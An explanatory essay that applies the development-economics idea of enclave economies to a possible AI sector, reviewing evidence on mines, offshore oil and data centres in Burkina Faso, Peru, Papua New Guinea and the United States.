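# Enclave economies and the prospect of AI-driven growth that excludes most people

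## What an enclave economy is and how the idea applies to AI

An enclave economy is a productive sector with few economic ties to the population around it. Mines, oil fields and plantations are the usual examples. A foreign company digs copper out of a desert, ships it to a port and employs a few thousand people, while the towns nearby change little. Development economists developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s to describe poor countries that exported raw materials. It could apply to advanced AI on a larger scale. If AI systems and robots came to do most production, the AI sector (these systems and robots, plus their chips, power stations and factories) might grow very fast and still hire few people, buy little from the rest of the population and pay its profits to a small group of owners.

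Phelps, Atienza and Arias (2015), in *Encore for the Enclave*, a study of Chilean mining, define an enclave as a bounded place that depends on one or a few large firms, specialises heavily in one activity, and uses the local economy mainly to get an input it needs. According to Addison and Roe (2024), in *Extractive industries*, enclaves in poor countries today import their machinery, send their profits abroad, export ore with little processing, and sometimes fill most technical and managerial posts with foreigners. They also list high labour productivity as a trait. An enclave can therefore be a very well-run business that employs few people, as a modern mine does, because each worker produces so much.

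An enclave can also make a country look richer than most of its people are. Addison and Roe's example is Equatorial Guinea, which counts as an upper-middle-income country because of its oil, though three-quarters of its roughly 1.5 million people are poor.

### From Singer to Hirschman

The economists Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer published closely related arguments in May 1950, Prebisch in the English version of a United Nations study and Singer in an article (Toye and Toye, 2003, *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis*). The Prebisch-Singer thesis holds that the prices of raw materials tend to fall over the long run relative to the prices of manufactures, so a country must export more and more copper to buy the same machine.

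That claim is about the price at which an enclave sells. Singer's article, *The Distribution of Gains between Investing and Borrowing Countries*, also made a claim about where the money goes afterwards. Singer argued that the mines and plantations foreign investors had built in poor countries were part of the host economy only geographically. Economically, they were outposts of the investors' home countries, where most of the further business created by the investment took place. The two claims are independent, since a mine could enjoy rising prices for decades and still be an outpost. *The Political Economy of the Resource Curse*, Ross's review of why mineral-rich countries so often grow slowly, lists them separately among the four most prominent economic explanations. The claim about outposts is the one that matters for AI.

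Latin American writers of the 1960s made the enclave a political idea as well. Their school, dependency theory, attributed underdevelopment to a country's position in the world economy and to the domestic groups that gained from it. In *Dependency and development in Latin America*, translated from a 1969 book, Cardoso and Faletto (1979) present the colonial enclave as the typical case of extreme dependence, in which decisions about what a country produces and consumes follow the interests of richer economies. They distinguish enclaves from export economies under national control. Archetti, Cammack and Roberts (1987), in *Dependency and Development*, interpret this distinction as depending on whether the owners are foreign or domestic and having little to do with geography.

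Ownership doesn't work well as a test of whether an AI sector is an enclave. By that test, a fully automated mine with local shareholders would count as part of the national economy, and so would an American AI sector with American owners, no matter how few Americans earned anything from it. It would be better to measure a sector's ties to the rest of the economy directly.

In *A Dissenter's Confession*, a retrospective on his own work, the economist Albert Hirschman traces the concept of a linkage to the four and a half years he spent in Colombia from 1952, first as a government adviser and then as a consultant. He noticed that new factories there gave rise to suppliers. In the loose sense, a linkage is any channel through which one sector's activity creates income elsewhere. Hirschman's own definition was stricter, since it required that one activity create pressures that lead people to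 take up a new one. A mine's canteen creates income when it buys more bread from an existing baker, but it creates a linkage in Hirschman's sense only if somebody opens a bakery because of it. The loose sense is enough for counting who gets what, but the strict one explains why development economists cared so much, because a place with many new bakeries and workshops can survive after the mine closes.

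### The four linkages of a mine

A mine's backward linkages are its ties to local suppliers of inputs such as timber, electricity, food and repairs. Its forward linkages are its ties to local businesses that use its output, such as a smelter or a wire factory. Backward linkages are often weak because mining equipment is complex, and forward linkages are often weak because processing is cheaper on a large scale in countries that already have the industry. *Where have all the Linkages Gone*, Horesh's study of Ghana's export industries, found that the mines imported their machinery and prompted little local manufacturing beyond some repair shops. They did bring a railway to the port of Sekondi, which opened the west of the country to trade.

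The consumption linkage works through what earners spend. Hirschman describes a sequence in which people first spend their new incomes on imported goods, and local producers replace those imports once the market is large enough. A mine with a small payroll may never create a market that large. Horesh points out that the effect can even be negative, when the imported goods ruin local crafts.

The remaining linkage is the fiscal one, in which the state taxes the new income and invests the money elsewhere. It can tax the income directly, through royalties and export duties, or indirectly, through tariffs on the imports that the income pays for. Hirschman thought that some linkages usually come at the expense of others, and he expected the fiscal linkage to be strongest where the others were missing, partly because foreign owners are easier to tax. This is a hopeful idea for anyone worried about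 enclaves, since it would mean that the state can most easily tax the sectors that otherwise do the least for the rest of the economy.

In Ghana in 1960, by Horesh's figures, taxes took about 7% of the value of mineral exports and over 30% of the value of cocoa, which small farmers grew. Tax per worker was about the same in the two industries, which implies that cocoa contributed more because it had some ten times as many workers. One country in one year cannot show that enclaves escape tax in general, but this case does show that an industry can be easy to tax and still be taxed lightly. Hirschman also insisted, in a passage that Phelps and colleagues quote, that the linkage requires a state able to invest the revenue productively.

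Each linkage can be strong or weak, so an economy can be more or less of an enclave. Phelps and colleagues cite a 1977 study by Richard Weisskoff and Edward Wolff that distinguished 16 types by combining linkages.

### The accounts of a mine

A hypothetical mine illustrates the arithmetic. In one year it sells all its ore abroad for 1,000 units of currency, and the money goes to seven groups.

| Who receives it | Amount | Resident in the country? |
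|---|---|---|
| Local suppliers | 80 | Yes |
| Foreign suppliers | 320 | No |
| Local workers | 50 | Yes |
| The state, in tax | 150 | Yes |
| Local shareholders | 20 | Yes |
| Foreign staff who fly in for their shifts | 50 | No |
| Foreign owners | 330 | No |

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures the value that production adds inside a country's borders, whoever receives the income. The mine buys 400 of inputs and sells 1,000 of ore, so it adds 600 to GDP. National income measures what residents receive. Foreign staff take 50 of the 600 and foreign owners take 330, so the mine adds 220 to national income: 50 in local wages, 150 in tax and 20 in local dividends.

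Neither figure includes the 80 paid to local suppliers, because it is part of their output, not the mine's. If the suppliers would otherwise have sold the same goods to someone else, both totals stay the same. If they would otherwise have been idle, and they bought no imports to supply the mine, both totals rise by 80, to 680 and 300. The gap is 380 in either case.

The invented mine is close to the real ones in the share of earnings that leaves the country. Horesh put the profits and salaries that left Ghana at perhaps more than a third of the mines' gross export earnings, and here the figure is 38%. But the invented mine pays 15% of its sales in tax, compared with 7% in Ghana. The higher rate matters because more than two-thirds of what residents get from this mine passes through the treasury. Without the tax, they would get 70 out of 600.

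If a handful of rich residents bought out the foreign owners, national income would rise from 220 to 550, close to GDP, but everyone else would still receive 220. Comparing GDP with national income therefore detects an enclave only when its owners live abroad. If the owners of an AI sector lived in the country, the two figures could be close even while most people gained very little. In that case, a better measure is the income of everyone who is not a major owner.

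GDP may barely reflect the AI sector's growth. The newsletter Import AI described a 2026 paper by economists from the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada that treats the American AI sector as a single economic entity. The newsletter put the sector's growth at 2,000% a year, nearly all of it missing from conventional GDP statistics. If the paper is right, the AI sector differs in this respect from a mine, which raises GDP and makes its host country look richer than its residents are.

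### The AI hypothesis, premise by premise

The claim that AI could become an enclave on the scale of a whole economy bundles together several claims that could be true or false separately:

1. The AI sector needs little human labour.
2. It buys little from people.
3. It does not need people as customers.
4. Few people own it.
5. All of this lasts.

The premise about labour has the most developed economic theory behind it. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the economically valuable work that people do, can do that work using compute, the processing capacity that runs AI systems. In his model, people may still do some work, but growth does not depend on it. The economist W. Arthur Lewis's model of development was hopeful because its modern sector drew workers out of a poor traditional one, and an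 AI-run sector that did not hire would lack that feature.

An AI sector with no employees could still pay people for electricity, land or spare parts, so the argument that it would be an enclave needs separate assumptions about what it buys and who its customers are. A mine can operate without local customers because it sells to buyers elsewhere, but an AI sector could do without most people as customers only if its owners, governments or other machines took its output.

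These three premises are likely to be either all true or all false, since machines able to do all human work could presumably also make their own spare parts. Ownership could vary independently of them. If every citizen held an equal share in the AI sector, it could employ nobody, buy from nobody and sell nothing to the public, and yet exclude no one, because dividends would provide the income that wages provide now. The fiscal linkage could have a similar effect without any change of owners. So even if the technology develops as hypothesized, exclusion would still depend on law and politics.

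It also depends on how long the arrangement lasts. Addison and Roe argue that governments too readily accept enclaves as inevitable, when mines could share power and transport links with their neighbours and local firms could learn to supply the mines. Australia, Canada and Norway all built wider economies around their resources. African heads of state also adopted the view in 2009 that mining's enclave character could be overcome, though Addison and Roe find the progress since then disappointing. Their remedy assumes that a mine needs things which people nearby could learn to provide. Where machines could provide them more cheaply, training local suppliers would not help, and governments would have to rely on tax and ownership instead. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays, expresses doubt that governments would maintain even those, comparing them to oil states that have little reason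 to invest in their people.

The five premises don't imply that anyone will become poorer. A sector completely sealed off from the rest of the economy would leave everyone outside it as well off as before. To make them poorer, it would also have to take something they rely on, such as their jobs, customers or land. Predicting that people will become poorer therefore requires more evidence than predicting that they will be excluded from growth.

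The hypothesis also covers two different kinds of economy. In one, machines do the work and a small group of people enjoys the results. Production still depends on what people want, and there are identifiable owners to tax or bargain with, who may well pay other people for services they prefer to get from a human. In the other, machines produce only for machines. Factories build robots that build power stations to run the computers that design the next factories, and people get almost nothing to consume. If an owner in the first economy reinvested all their income forever, it would closely resemble the second, which is one reason people confuse them.

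Mixed cases are possible. One came up in a June 2026 interview with Alex Imas and Phil Trammell on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In it, a human economy of baristas and ballerinas exists beside a largely closed "machine-only economy" and loses money to it whenever people buy automated goods. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a paper about AI agents that trade with one another, classifies such systems by how permeable their boundary with the human economy is. It presents a tight boundary as a possible safeguard, because a crash among the agents would be less likely to spread to people. The same boundary could also keep income from reaching people. The paper adds that no single actor controls how permeable an economy is, so a closed AI sector could arise without anyone choosing it.

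An AI sector that covered most of the world's production would differ from a mine in two ways. First, the money that leaves a mine's host country reaches people elsewhere. Of the hypothetical mine's 1,000, about 700 goes to equipment makers, staff and shareholders abroad, and Singer's complaint was that the investing country received the benefits. The AI sector would have no outside economy for its benefits to reach. Second, a mine depends on foreign buyers, who could stop buying, while the AI sector might not depend on outside customers.

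A mine also runs out. Phelps and colleagues list this impermanence among the characteristics of enclaves, and Addison and Roe warn that a region can be left with little to live on once the ore is gone or no longer worth mining. An AI sector could put its profits into more chips and power stations and keep growing until it ran short of something fixed in supply, such as land. The exclusion would then have no natural end, and neither would the public revenue if a government managed to tax the sector.

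## What mines and oil fields have brought to the people around them

Early research on resource wealth compared whole countries, which made it hard to separate the effects of a mine from other differences between countries. Newer studies compare households or districts within a single country. According to *Dutch Disease and the Resource Curse* (2026), a review of this research, these newer studies document benefits that stay close to the mine. Most of the studies below are about wages and local purchases, the two ways a mine can pay its neighbours directly.

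### Two ways to mine gold in Burkina Faso

Burkina Faso has two gold industries that compete for the same ground. In artisanal mining, small teams dig narrow shafts with hand tools and share the ore with whoever paid to open the shaft. Newcomers can join a team or start their own shaft. In industrial mining, a foreign company fences off a large deposit and works it with imported machinery. *The Gold Digger and the Machine* (Bazillier and Girard, 2020) compared the effects of both on nearby households. Near artisanal mines, a 1% rise in the gold price raised consumption by 0.12%. The opening of an industrial mine had no measurable effect on local consumption.

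People may take up digging because they are poor, so simply comparing people near mines with people elsewhere would have been misleading. Bazillier and Girard avoided this problem by using geology and the world gold price. Nearly all of Burkina Faso's gold lies in belts of a rock called Birimian greenstone, whose location residents could not affect. The price of gold roughly quadrupled between 1998 and 2014, and Burkina Faso, which produced only 28 tons in 2012, was too small a producer to influence it. If digging brings in money, households near the deposits should have become better off relative to others as the price rose.

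In a 2018 working-paper version of the study, Bazillier and Girard tested this with surveys of about 30,500 households from 1998, 2003, 2009 and 2014. In simplified form, their equation is:

ln C = α(A × ln P) + βA + controls

Here C is a household's consumption per person and P is the gold price. A equals 1 if the household lives within 10 kilometres of a registered artisanal site and 0 otherwise. The term βA lets the two groups start at different levels, and α measures how much more strongly consumption near the sites responds to the price. The controls include a separate term for each municipality and each survey year. In this version α was 0.15, slightly above the published 0.12.

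The method works only if consumption in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the gold boom. The trends were parallel between 1998 and 2003, before the gold price rose sharply. Households near the sites consumed about 10% less than comparable households elsewhere during that period, and about 9% more during the boom. The effect faded with distance, and Bazillier and Girard could not detect it beyond 20 kilometres. They estimate the gain at about five euro cents per person per day, compared with average daily consumption of 50 cents per person in their sample.

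The gains went to people who could dig or could sell to diggers. Many diggers are farmers who mine in the dry season, when the fields need little work. About 640,800 people had mining as their main activity in February and March 2014, but only 37,200 did in August and September. Households in trade and services gained even more than farming households, probably because diggers spend money on water, tools, beer and motorcycles. Civil servants, whose pay is fixed, gained nothing. This suggests that the boom did more than push up local prices, which would have raised civil servants' spending too.

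The evidence on industrial mines is weaker. Eight of them opened between 2007 and 2014, and gold rose from 2% of the country's exports to 55%. Together the mines declared 6,464 employees, many of whom slept in dormitories inside the fence. Bazillier and Girard compared households within 25 kilometres of these mines with households elsewhere, before and after each opening. Their main estimate is a fall in consumption of about 5%, but the standard error implies a 95% range from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 11%. That range only just includes a gain as large as the one around artisanal mines. Consumption near the future industrial mines also had not moved in parallel with the rest of the country before they opened, so this comparison is less reliable than the one for artisanal mines. A safer reading is that the industrial mines transformed the country's exports but did not raise their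 neighbours' consumption by enough for a large survey to detect.

Households working in services may have lost when an industrial mine opened nearby. They had gained the most from artisanal mining, and their consumption fell when the industrial mine opened. Bazillier and Girard suggest that the mine's fence shut out the diggers who had been their customers, though they call the evidence only suggestive. If they are right, the industrial mines not only bypassed the people around them but also took away a resource those people had been living on. This might help explain the anger at Karma, a mine construction site where equipment worth three to six million euros burned after a protest in January 2015.

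Machinery accounts for only part of the contrast, because the two kinds of mine also differ in who owns the gold. Diggers and shaft owners usually split an artisanal shaft's ore equally, while the company running an industrial mine keeps what is left after costs and taxes. A village that owned an industrial mine might do very well out of it even if hardly anyone worked there.

The state also gets much more from the industrial mines. In 2014 they paid it 19% of the value of their declared production, compared with 5% for artisanal mines. In *Artisanal mines*, a short summary of the research, Girard and Bazillier put the industrial mines' contribution to the national budget at 290 million euros in 2016, or a little over four cents a day for each of some 18 million inhabitants. The gain around artisanal mines was five cents a day for the roughly 3.3 million people who lived within 10 kilometres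 of one, or about 60 million euros a year. So the industrial mines' tax payments were worth several times the local gain from the artisanal boom, if the state spent them on things people needed. The study can't show whether it did, because the yearly controls absorb any benefit spread evenly across the country.

Artisanal mining didn't lead to a more developed economy either. In *Artisanal mining and urbanization in Africa*, Girard and Pignède (2026) attribute about 5% of urban population growth in sub-Saharan Africa since 1975 to small-scale gold mining. Most of this growth was in new towns in remote places with poor infrastructure. Towns exposed to mining had little industry and lower living standards than other towns. These findings are consistent with the results from Burkina Faso, where the areas around artisanal mines also started out poorer and gained from a higher gold price. They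 suggest that a sector can spread income widely without creating much other economic activity.

### What Yanacocha bought from its neighbours

Yanacocha, a huge gold mine in the highlands of northern Peru, is the best-known case of an industrial mine that raised incomes around it. *Natural Resources and Local Communities* (Aragón and Rud, 2013) used yearly household surveys from 1997 to 2006 to track incomes as the mine bought more from local suppliers. Real incomes rose in the mine's supply market and the surrounding area, but the study found no such effect farther away. An early version, *The Blessing of Natural Resources* (2009), estimated that real incomes rose 1.7% for every 10% increase in the mine's local purchases. At that rate, doubling those purchases would raise incomes in the area by about 13%.

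Unskilled workers in other industries were among those who gained. When a mine buys more from local firms, those firms need more workers, and other employers have to pay more to keep theirs. The extra spending also raises the prices of things that can't be brought in from elsewhere, such as housing and haircuts. Aragón and Rud found that these prices rose, but the gains they measured were in real income, which accounts for local prices. In the 2009 version, they also ruled out the possibility that the gains came from local governments spending their share of mining taxes.

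Yanacocha bought locally partly because of company policy. Loayza, Mier y Teran and Rigolini point out in *Poverty, Inequality, and the Local Natural Resource Curse* (2013), a study of mining across Peru, that living standards around the mine improved only after international shareholders pressed it to buy more locally. They suspect that Yanacocha is a best case, both for this reason and because of its size. Bazillier and Girard offer two more reasons why it did better than the mines in Burkina Faso. Peru's economy produces a wider range of goods, so a mine can find more of what it needs there, and expanding an established mine may have different effects from opening a new one.

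Orihuela and Gamarra-Echenique (2019), in *Fading local effects*, re-examined Yanacocha once its output was declining and found that the gains had declined too. In their appendix, the estimated fall in poverty within 100 kilometres during the boom is almost the same size as the estimated rise during the bust (coefficients of −0.146 and 0.149). Unskilled services had benefited, but manufacturing and skilled services had not. Orihuela and Gamarra-Echenique therefore prefer to call this a boom and bust in consumption and to reserve the term "backward linkage" for effects on production, which is close to Hirschman's strict definition of a linkage.

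That criticism doesn't refute Aragón and Rud's main finding, and several years of higher income are worth a lot to a poor household. But it weakens the hope that a mine's purchases will start local growth that can continue without the mine. If machines took over the work of businesses that had grown up around an AI sector, those businesses would be in much the same position as the ones around an exhausted mine, even if the sector kept growing.

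### Richer and more unequal districts in Peru

Because a single mine might be unusual, it helps that Loayza and colleagues studied all of Peru's mining regions outside Lima. They compared 87 districts with mines to 1,195 without. They assumed that politics and roads may affect which region attracts mining companies, but that geology decides which district within a region gets the mine.

In 2007, consumption per person in the mining districts was about 10% higher than in other districts of the same province, and 14% higher than in provinces without mines. Extreme poverty was about 2.5 percentage points lower than in neighbouring districts of the province, and fewer people were illiterate. Loayza and colleagues found no significant difference between the same groups of districts in 1993, before the mining boom, which makes it much more likely that the mines caused the gap. Larger mines also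 had larger effects.

But consumption became more unequal in every district of the mining provinces, including those without a mine. Inequality rose most in the districts with mines. The gap between districts also widened, because most of the benefit stayed in the districts with mines. Loayza and colleagues think this inequality may be one source of the unrest over mining in Peru, where the national ombudsman counted 268 social conflicts in 2009 and linked 38% of them to mines.

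The wage gains also fluctuate. In a doctoral thesis on Peru between 2001 and 2019, Arbizu (2025) found that wages in mining districts moved strongly with the mining cycle and were well above those in other districts during booms. The share of people in work was lower in the mining districts, the opposite of what one would expect if mines helped mainly by creating jobs. Arbizu is more optimistic than Loayza and colleagues about how far the benefits spread, because living standards also improved in neighbouring districts for up to five years after production began.

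Peru is also a good place to study the effects of the fiscal linkage, because it returns half of the mining companies' corporate tax to the regions where they operate. The district with the mine gets 10% of this money, all districts in its province share 25%, and all districts in its department, the next level up, share 40%. Departmental governments and universities share the rest. Two similar districts can therefore receive very different amounts if a provincial boundary separates them. Loayza and colleagues used these differences to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the mine. They found no significant benefit from the money, although the scheme paid out about 1.6 billion dollars in 2007.

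An average like this can hide places where the money helped. *Commodity Booms* (2024) finds that large mining windfalls raised household incomes in Peruvian localities with capable governments, using measures of capability such as the presence of university-educated officials. Peru had been sharing the money this way for only about five years by 2007, so Loayza and colleagues may also have looked too early to see the benefits of roads and schools. Even so, the two studies together suggest that a formula for sharing revenue doesn't accomplish much where nobody can spend it well.

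### Oil that never comes ashore

Unlike both kinds of mine in Burkina Faso, an offshore oil field doesn't operate on land where other people live. In *Seeing Like an Oil Company* (2005), the anthropologist James Ferguson uses Angola as the extreme example. Its oil comes from under the sea and leaves by tanker, and much of the skilled workforce flies in from abroad and lives apart from everyone else. Ferguson contrasts this with Zambia's old copper towns, where the mining companies employed many people and built them houses, schools and hospitals. He argues that investment like Angola's goes from one enclosed site to another and bypasses the country in between.

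This separation explains how Angola's oil industry could keep expanding during a civil war that ruined much of the rest of the economy. A company that doesn't need local roads or suppliers loses little when they disappear. Ferguson describes how the industry is laid out but, unlike Bazillier and Girard, has no comparison group, so we can't tell from his account how much better off Angolans would have been if the oil had been on land.

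Two studies that Loayza and colleagues review suggest that location may matter less than the surrounding institutions. In the southern United States, oil-rich counties gained jobs, people, income and better infrastructure over the long run. In Brazil, oil brought municipalities more revenue, and their governments reported spending more, but household incomes and public services hardly improved.

Equatorial Guinea, Addison and Roe's example of a country that looks richer than its people are, also gets most of its oil from offshore fields. Few of its citizens could ever have expected to work on the platforms or supply them. But the population is so small that even a modest share of the oil income, well spent, could have made a large difference to each person. The government never had the foreign companies' profits to spend, but that alone can hardly explain why most people are still poor. The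 main failure was probably in how the government used its own share.

Papua New Guinea, a larger country that exports gold and other resources, has a similar problem. In *How Much of Economic Growth Trickles Down to the Population*, a World Bank study published in a journal in 2025, Baxi, Naidoo and Tandon compared the country's growth since 2009 with changes in household welfare. Poverty and access to several essential services hardly changed, while both improved substantially in the rest of the world. Baxi and colleagues conclude that very little of the growth may have reached the population, and that national output was less closely linked to household welfare there than in other resource-rich places.

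This does not quite prove that the resource sector did nothing for people, because poverty might have risen without it. A gain the size of the one found around Yanacocha would also barely change a national average if it reached only a few districts. But The Strategist's *Despite the resources boom, PNG poverty is still sky high* (2024), a commentary on the study, notes that the government was receiving both foreign aid and tax revenue from resources in these years. That money could have helped people who live far from any mine.

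### What is left to automate

Papua New Guinea's gold mines also offer a way to estimate what automation would take away. In the World Gold Council's *Country profile* (2025), the industry body reports that its members earned 1,576 million dollars in the country and paid 686 million of it to recipients there:

| Paid within Papua New Guinea to | Million dollars | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 328 | 21% |
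| Employees | 268 | 17% |
| Governments | 90 | 6% |

These are the companies' own figures, and they show what the mines paid but not what the payments did for anybody. Devpolicy Blog's *Who's monitoring the social impacts of PNG's mining industry?* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the industry's claims in general. By a rough calculation from these figures, the mines' payments within the country would fall from 44% of revenue to 27% if they needed no employees. The payments would probably fall further, because some suppliers exist to feed and transport the staff, and nearly a third of the 7,746 people who work at the mines are contractors.

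Some of the loss could come back as tax. If the state took 30% of profits and the new machines cost nothing, the 268 million saved on wages would become profit and the state would collect about 80 million of it, nearly doubling what governments now receive from these mines. The true figure would be lower because machines cost money. Automation would still shift income from workers to a treasury that might not spend it on them, and in Papua New Guinea the treasury's record is poor.

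Burkina Faso's industrial gold mines have far fewer jobs left to lose. Girard and Bazillier report that industrial mines produce ten times as much gold as artisanal ones, with about a hundredth of the workers at the peak of the 2014 season. These figures overstate the gap, because most diggers work only part of the year and smugglers take some artisanal gold abroad, but output per worker is probably still hundreds of times higher in the industrial mines. The switch from hand tools to heavy machinery had thus removed most of the labour long before anyone considered driverless trucks. Replacing the last few thousand employees would be a small change for the country by comparison, though a painful one for the employees.

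Automation can also move jobs without eliminating them. In the Pilbara, the iron-ore region of Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks that its staff supervise from Perth, roughly 1,500 kilometres away. The supervisors still earn wages and pay Australian taxes, but they spend their money in Perth. Automation weakens the mine's tie to the national economy only to the extent that it eliminates jobs, but a town near the mine loses customers whether the jobs are eliminated or moved.

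### Why some mines spread income and others don't

What people nearby can sell seems to explain more of the pattern than the number of jobs does. Yanacocha was a mechanised mine, and the gains that Aragón and Rud measured came through its suppliers. In Burkina Faso, villagers and local traders could provide the food, rope and shovels that diggers wanted, but not the giant mills and generators that an industrial mine uses.

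The size of a mining sector limits how much it can benefit a country. The gold mines in the World Gold Council's figures pay out a good part of their revenue inside Papua New Guinea, yet these payments equal only about 2% of the country's GDP, and the mines employ about one in 500 of its workers. Mines of that size could benefit the people around them and still leave national poverty almost unchanged. A sector that produced most of a country's output could make a visible difference to everyone even if it passed on only a small fraction of what it earned, provided there was some channel for doing so.

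Mines pay wages and buy local goods because they need labour and supplies. In Burkina Faso's gold fields, some people also received money because the diggers recognised their claim to the ground. Under the diggers' informal rules, a landowner who had neither dug nor paid for a shaft could collect a fixed rent or a share of the ore. Some communities also bargained with the diggers for contributions, which paid for a water pump, a mosque or school classrooms. Since these payments are based on a claim to the ground, they need not end if the diggers get better tools and need fewer workers. An industrial mine operates under a government permit, which gives the company the legal right to the ore. What the neighbours can claim then depends on what the government asked for when it granted the permit, and on whether it passes the money on.

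## What AI data centres bring to the places that host them

A data centre is a building full of computers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. It resembles a mine more than anything else in the AI sector today does, because it costs a great deal, stands in one place and employs few people. According to Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (2026), a large American campus typically costs 500 million to 2 billion dollars and employs 50 to 200 people, or roughly 10 million dollars of investment per permanent job. The advocacy group Food & Water Watch estimated in *New Research Debunks Data Center Industry Job Claims* (2026) that as few as 23,000 people held permanent jobs in American data centres in 2024. That is about 0.01% of US employment, whereas gold mines employ about 0.2% of workers in Papua New Guinea.

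So the wages a data centre pays directly can't matter much to a national economy. The centre could still help people nearby a lot if it led to other work in the area, as the Yanacocha gold mine did.

### How many jobs follow a data centre

Data centres tend to open in places that are already doing well. Bahar and Wright studied 93 US counties that got their first large data centre between 2008 and 2024. From 2003 to 2007, before any of these had opened, private employment grew by 13.6% in those counties and by 7.8% in other counties. Simply comparing employment before and after a data centre opens therefore overstates its effect, because the difference includes growth that was coming anyway.

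To avoid this, Bahar and Wright built a "synthetic control" for each county. They took the 200 counties closest to it in size that had no large data centre, and found the weighted average of them whose employment had followed the same path before the opening. If employment then grew by 10% in the real county and 6% in the weighted average, the estimated effect would be about 4%. These are their estimates beside those of a simple regression:

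| Employment in | Simple regression | Synthetic control, six years after opening |
|---|---|---|
| All private industries | +14.6% | +4.2% |
| Construction | +18.4% | +10.9% |
| Information | +41.0% | +22.4% |
| Professional services | +29.0% | +16.8% |

The simple method overstates the effect on total employment more than threefold. Bahar and Wright say in their magazine summary, *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*, that some industry-sponsored reports make this error.

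The effect on total employment was close to zero in the opening year and grew slowly. Construction employment rose immediately and kept rising, probably because about half of the counties went on to get more data centres. But even the 4.2% estimate is shaky. It implies about 4,400 extra jobs in the median county, which is a lot for facilities with so few staff. Bahar and Wright also ran the same procedure on 300 counties that had no large data centre, using made-up opening dates, and more than half of them showed a gap at least that big. An average over 90 counties is more reliable than any one county's gap, but this result still casts some doubt on the estimate.

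*New evidence on data center employment effects*, Brookings' updated policy brief, revises the earlier results using about 1,500 facilities and county employment data from 2003 to 2024. It compares places where data centres opened with places where companies announced one and then cancelled it. This is a better comparison in principle, because companies had chosen both sets of places. Over the first decade, employment rose by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications. Both industries are small in most counties, so this comes to only 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change, although the May paper had found a rise of about 3%. The brief no longer gives a figure for total employment. The comparison includes only 52 cancelled projects, and some may have failed for reasons that also affected local jobs, so the results will probably be revised again.

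Two other studies also suggest that data centres create few local jobs. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Hicks, Boyce and colleagues, 2026) followed all 254 Texas counties from 2000 to 2024 and found a short-lived rise in construction employment and a negligible long-term effect. A study from the MIT Center for Real Estate, described in *This New Study Shows If Data Centers Are Actually Creating New Jobs* (Corbett, 2026), covered 1,584 data centres and found about 2.74 local jobs per megawatt of capacity after several years. Most of these jobs were in warehousing, transport and technical services. Shops and restaurants gained little, which suggests a weak consumption linkage.

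At that rate, a 100-megawatt data centre would bring about 270 jobs. The Brazilian consultancy FGV Projetos estimated 1,860 permanent jobs for an AI data centre of the same size, according to *Data Centers* (2026), a paper on computing infrastructure in Brazil. A data centre company helped pay for that estimate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *One Mid-Sized Data Center Can Generate Nearly $700 Million in Economic Output* (2026) puts the figure as high as 5,200 jobs for one mid-sized facility.

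Numbers this large usually come from input-output models. As *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains, these models multiply a project's spending by a number of jobs per dollar, then add jobs at suppliers and jobs that depend on workers' spending. The result is a gross total, so it includes the job of an electrician who would otherwise have wired a hospital. Similarly, the hypothetical mine's suppliers might have sold the same goods to someone else.

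### Who runs the data centre

Hyperscale operators such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft build data centres for their own computing. Colocation operators such as Equinix rent out space to other companies, whose staff may never visit. Both kinds of data centre need a lot of capital and few workers. If only one kind brings other jobs to a county, the size of the investment and the wages paid on site can't easily explain the difference. The remaining explanation is the operator's business with local firms, known as backward linkage. Comparing the two kinds is about as close as anyone has come to isolating that effect for data centres.

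In the May paper, Bahar and Wright found that employment in the information sector (telecommunications, data processing, publishing and internet companies) rose by 43% in counties with only hyperscale data centres but did not rise in counties with only colocation ones. The increase was only about 290 jobs, because hyperscale operators favour small counties where the sector is tiny. When Bahar and Wright paired counties of similar size, a gap of 36 percentage points remained. Around hyperscale data centres, the number of information businesses rose by 26% and the number of construction businesses by 18%. If those businesses opened to serve the data centres, they are a linkage even in Hirschman's strict sense.

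Eight days later the same economists published a test, which that explanation mostly failed. Bahar and Wright (2026), in *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?*, split the information sector into its parts. Local purchasing should show up in telecommunications, which includes the firms that install fibre-optic cable, but telecommunications grew by similar amounts around both kinds of data centre, 46% and 36%. Most of the gap came from a category made up largely of web publishers and search companies. These companies use computing and don't supply data centres with anything, so this would be a forward linkage. This pattern reversed among data centres opened from 2017 on, though that comparison rests on only 15 counties.

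The updated Brookings brief again suggests that suppliers explain the gains, since it finds that telecommunications gained only where the operator was hyperscale. The same research project has now supported two different explanations. It seems fairly likely that the operator matters, but it is still unclear which linkage is responsible. Records of what data centres buy, like the purchasing data for Yanacocha, would help settle this.

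### Cities and rural counties

The host economy may matter as much as the operator. Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, compared counties before and after they got their first data centre with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by 0.9% in the first three years and by about 3.5% in the longer term. In metropolitan counties it rose by 4.1% and wages by 5.5%, with negligible effects elsewhere. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, an article on the study, explains that cities already have the contractors, suppliers and skilled workers a data centre needs. A rural facility often has fewer than 100 permanent staff and brings in specialised services from outside. Bazillier and Girard gave much the same reason for Yanacocha's advantage over the mines of Burkina Faso.

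The May paper by Bahar and Wright found the opposite, with gains of 5.6% in "rural" counties and 3.3% in "urban" ones. But they divided the two groups at the median size of the counties in their sample, so a small metropolitan county could count as rural.

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, object that a county's first data centre usually arrives when the county's prospects are good, which could distort Yue and Zeng's results. They instead predicted where data centres would grow from two older facts about each county: its distance from long-distance fibre lines and its number of college-educated city dwellers in 1980. Like Yue and Zeng, they found gains in employment and in the number of businesses between 1995 and 2020, as well as higher electricity prices.

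Their method has a similar weakness, since well-connected, educated counties might have prospered in the internet age without data centres. Bahar and Wright stopped relying on a related method, based on high-voltage substations, because it also "predicted" growth in manufacturing and finance, which data centres shouldn't affect.

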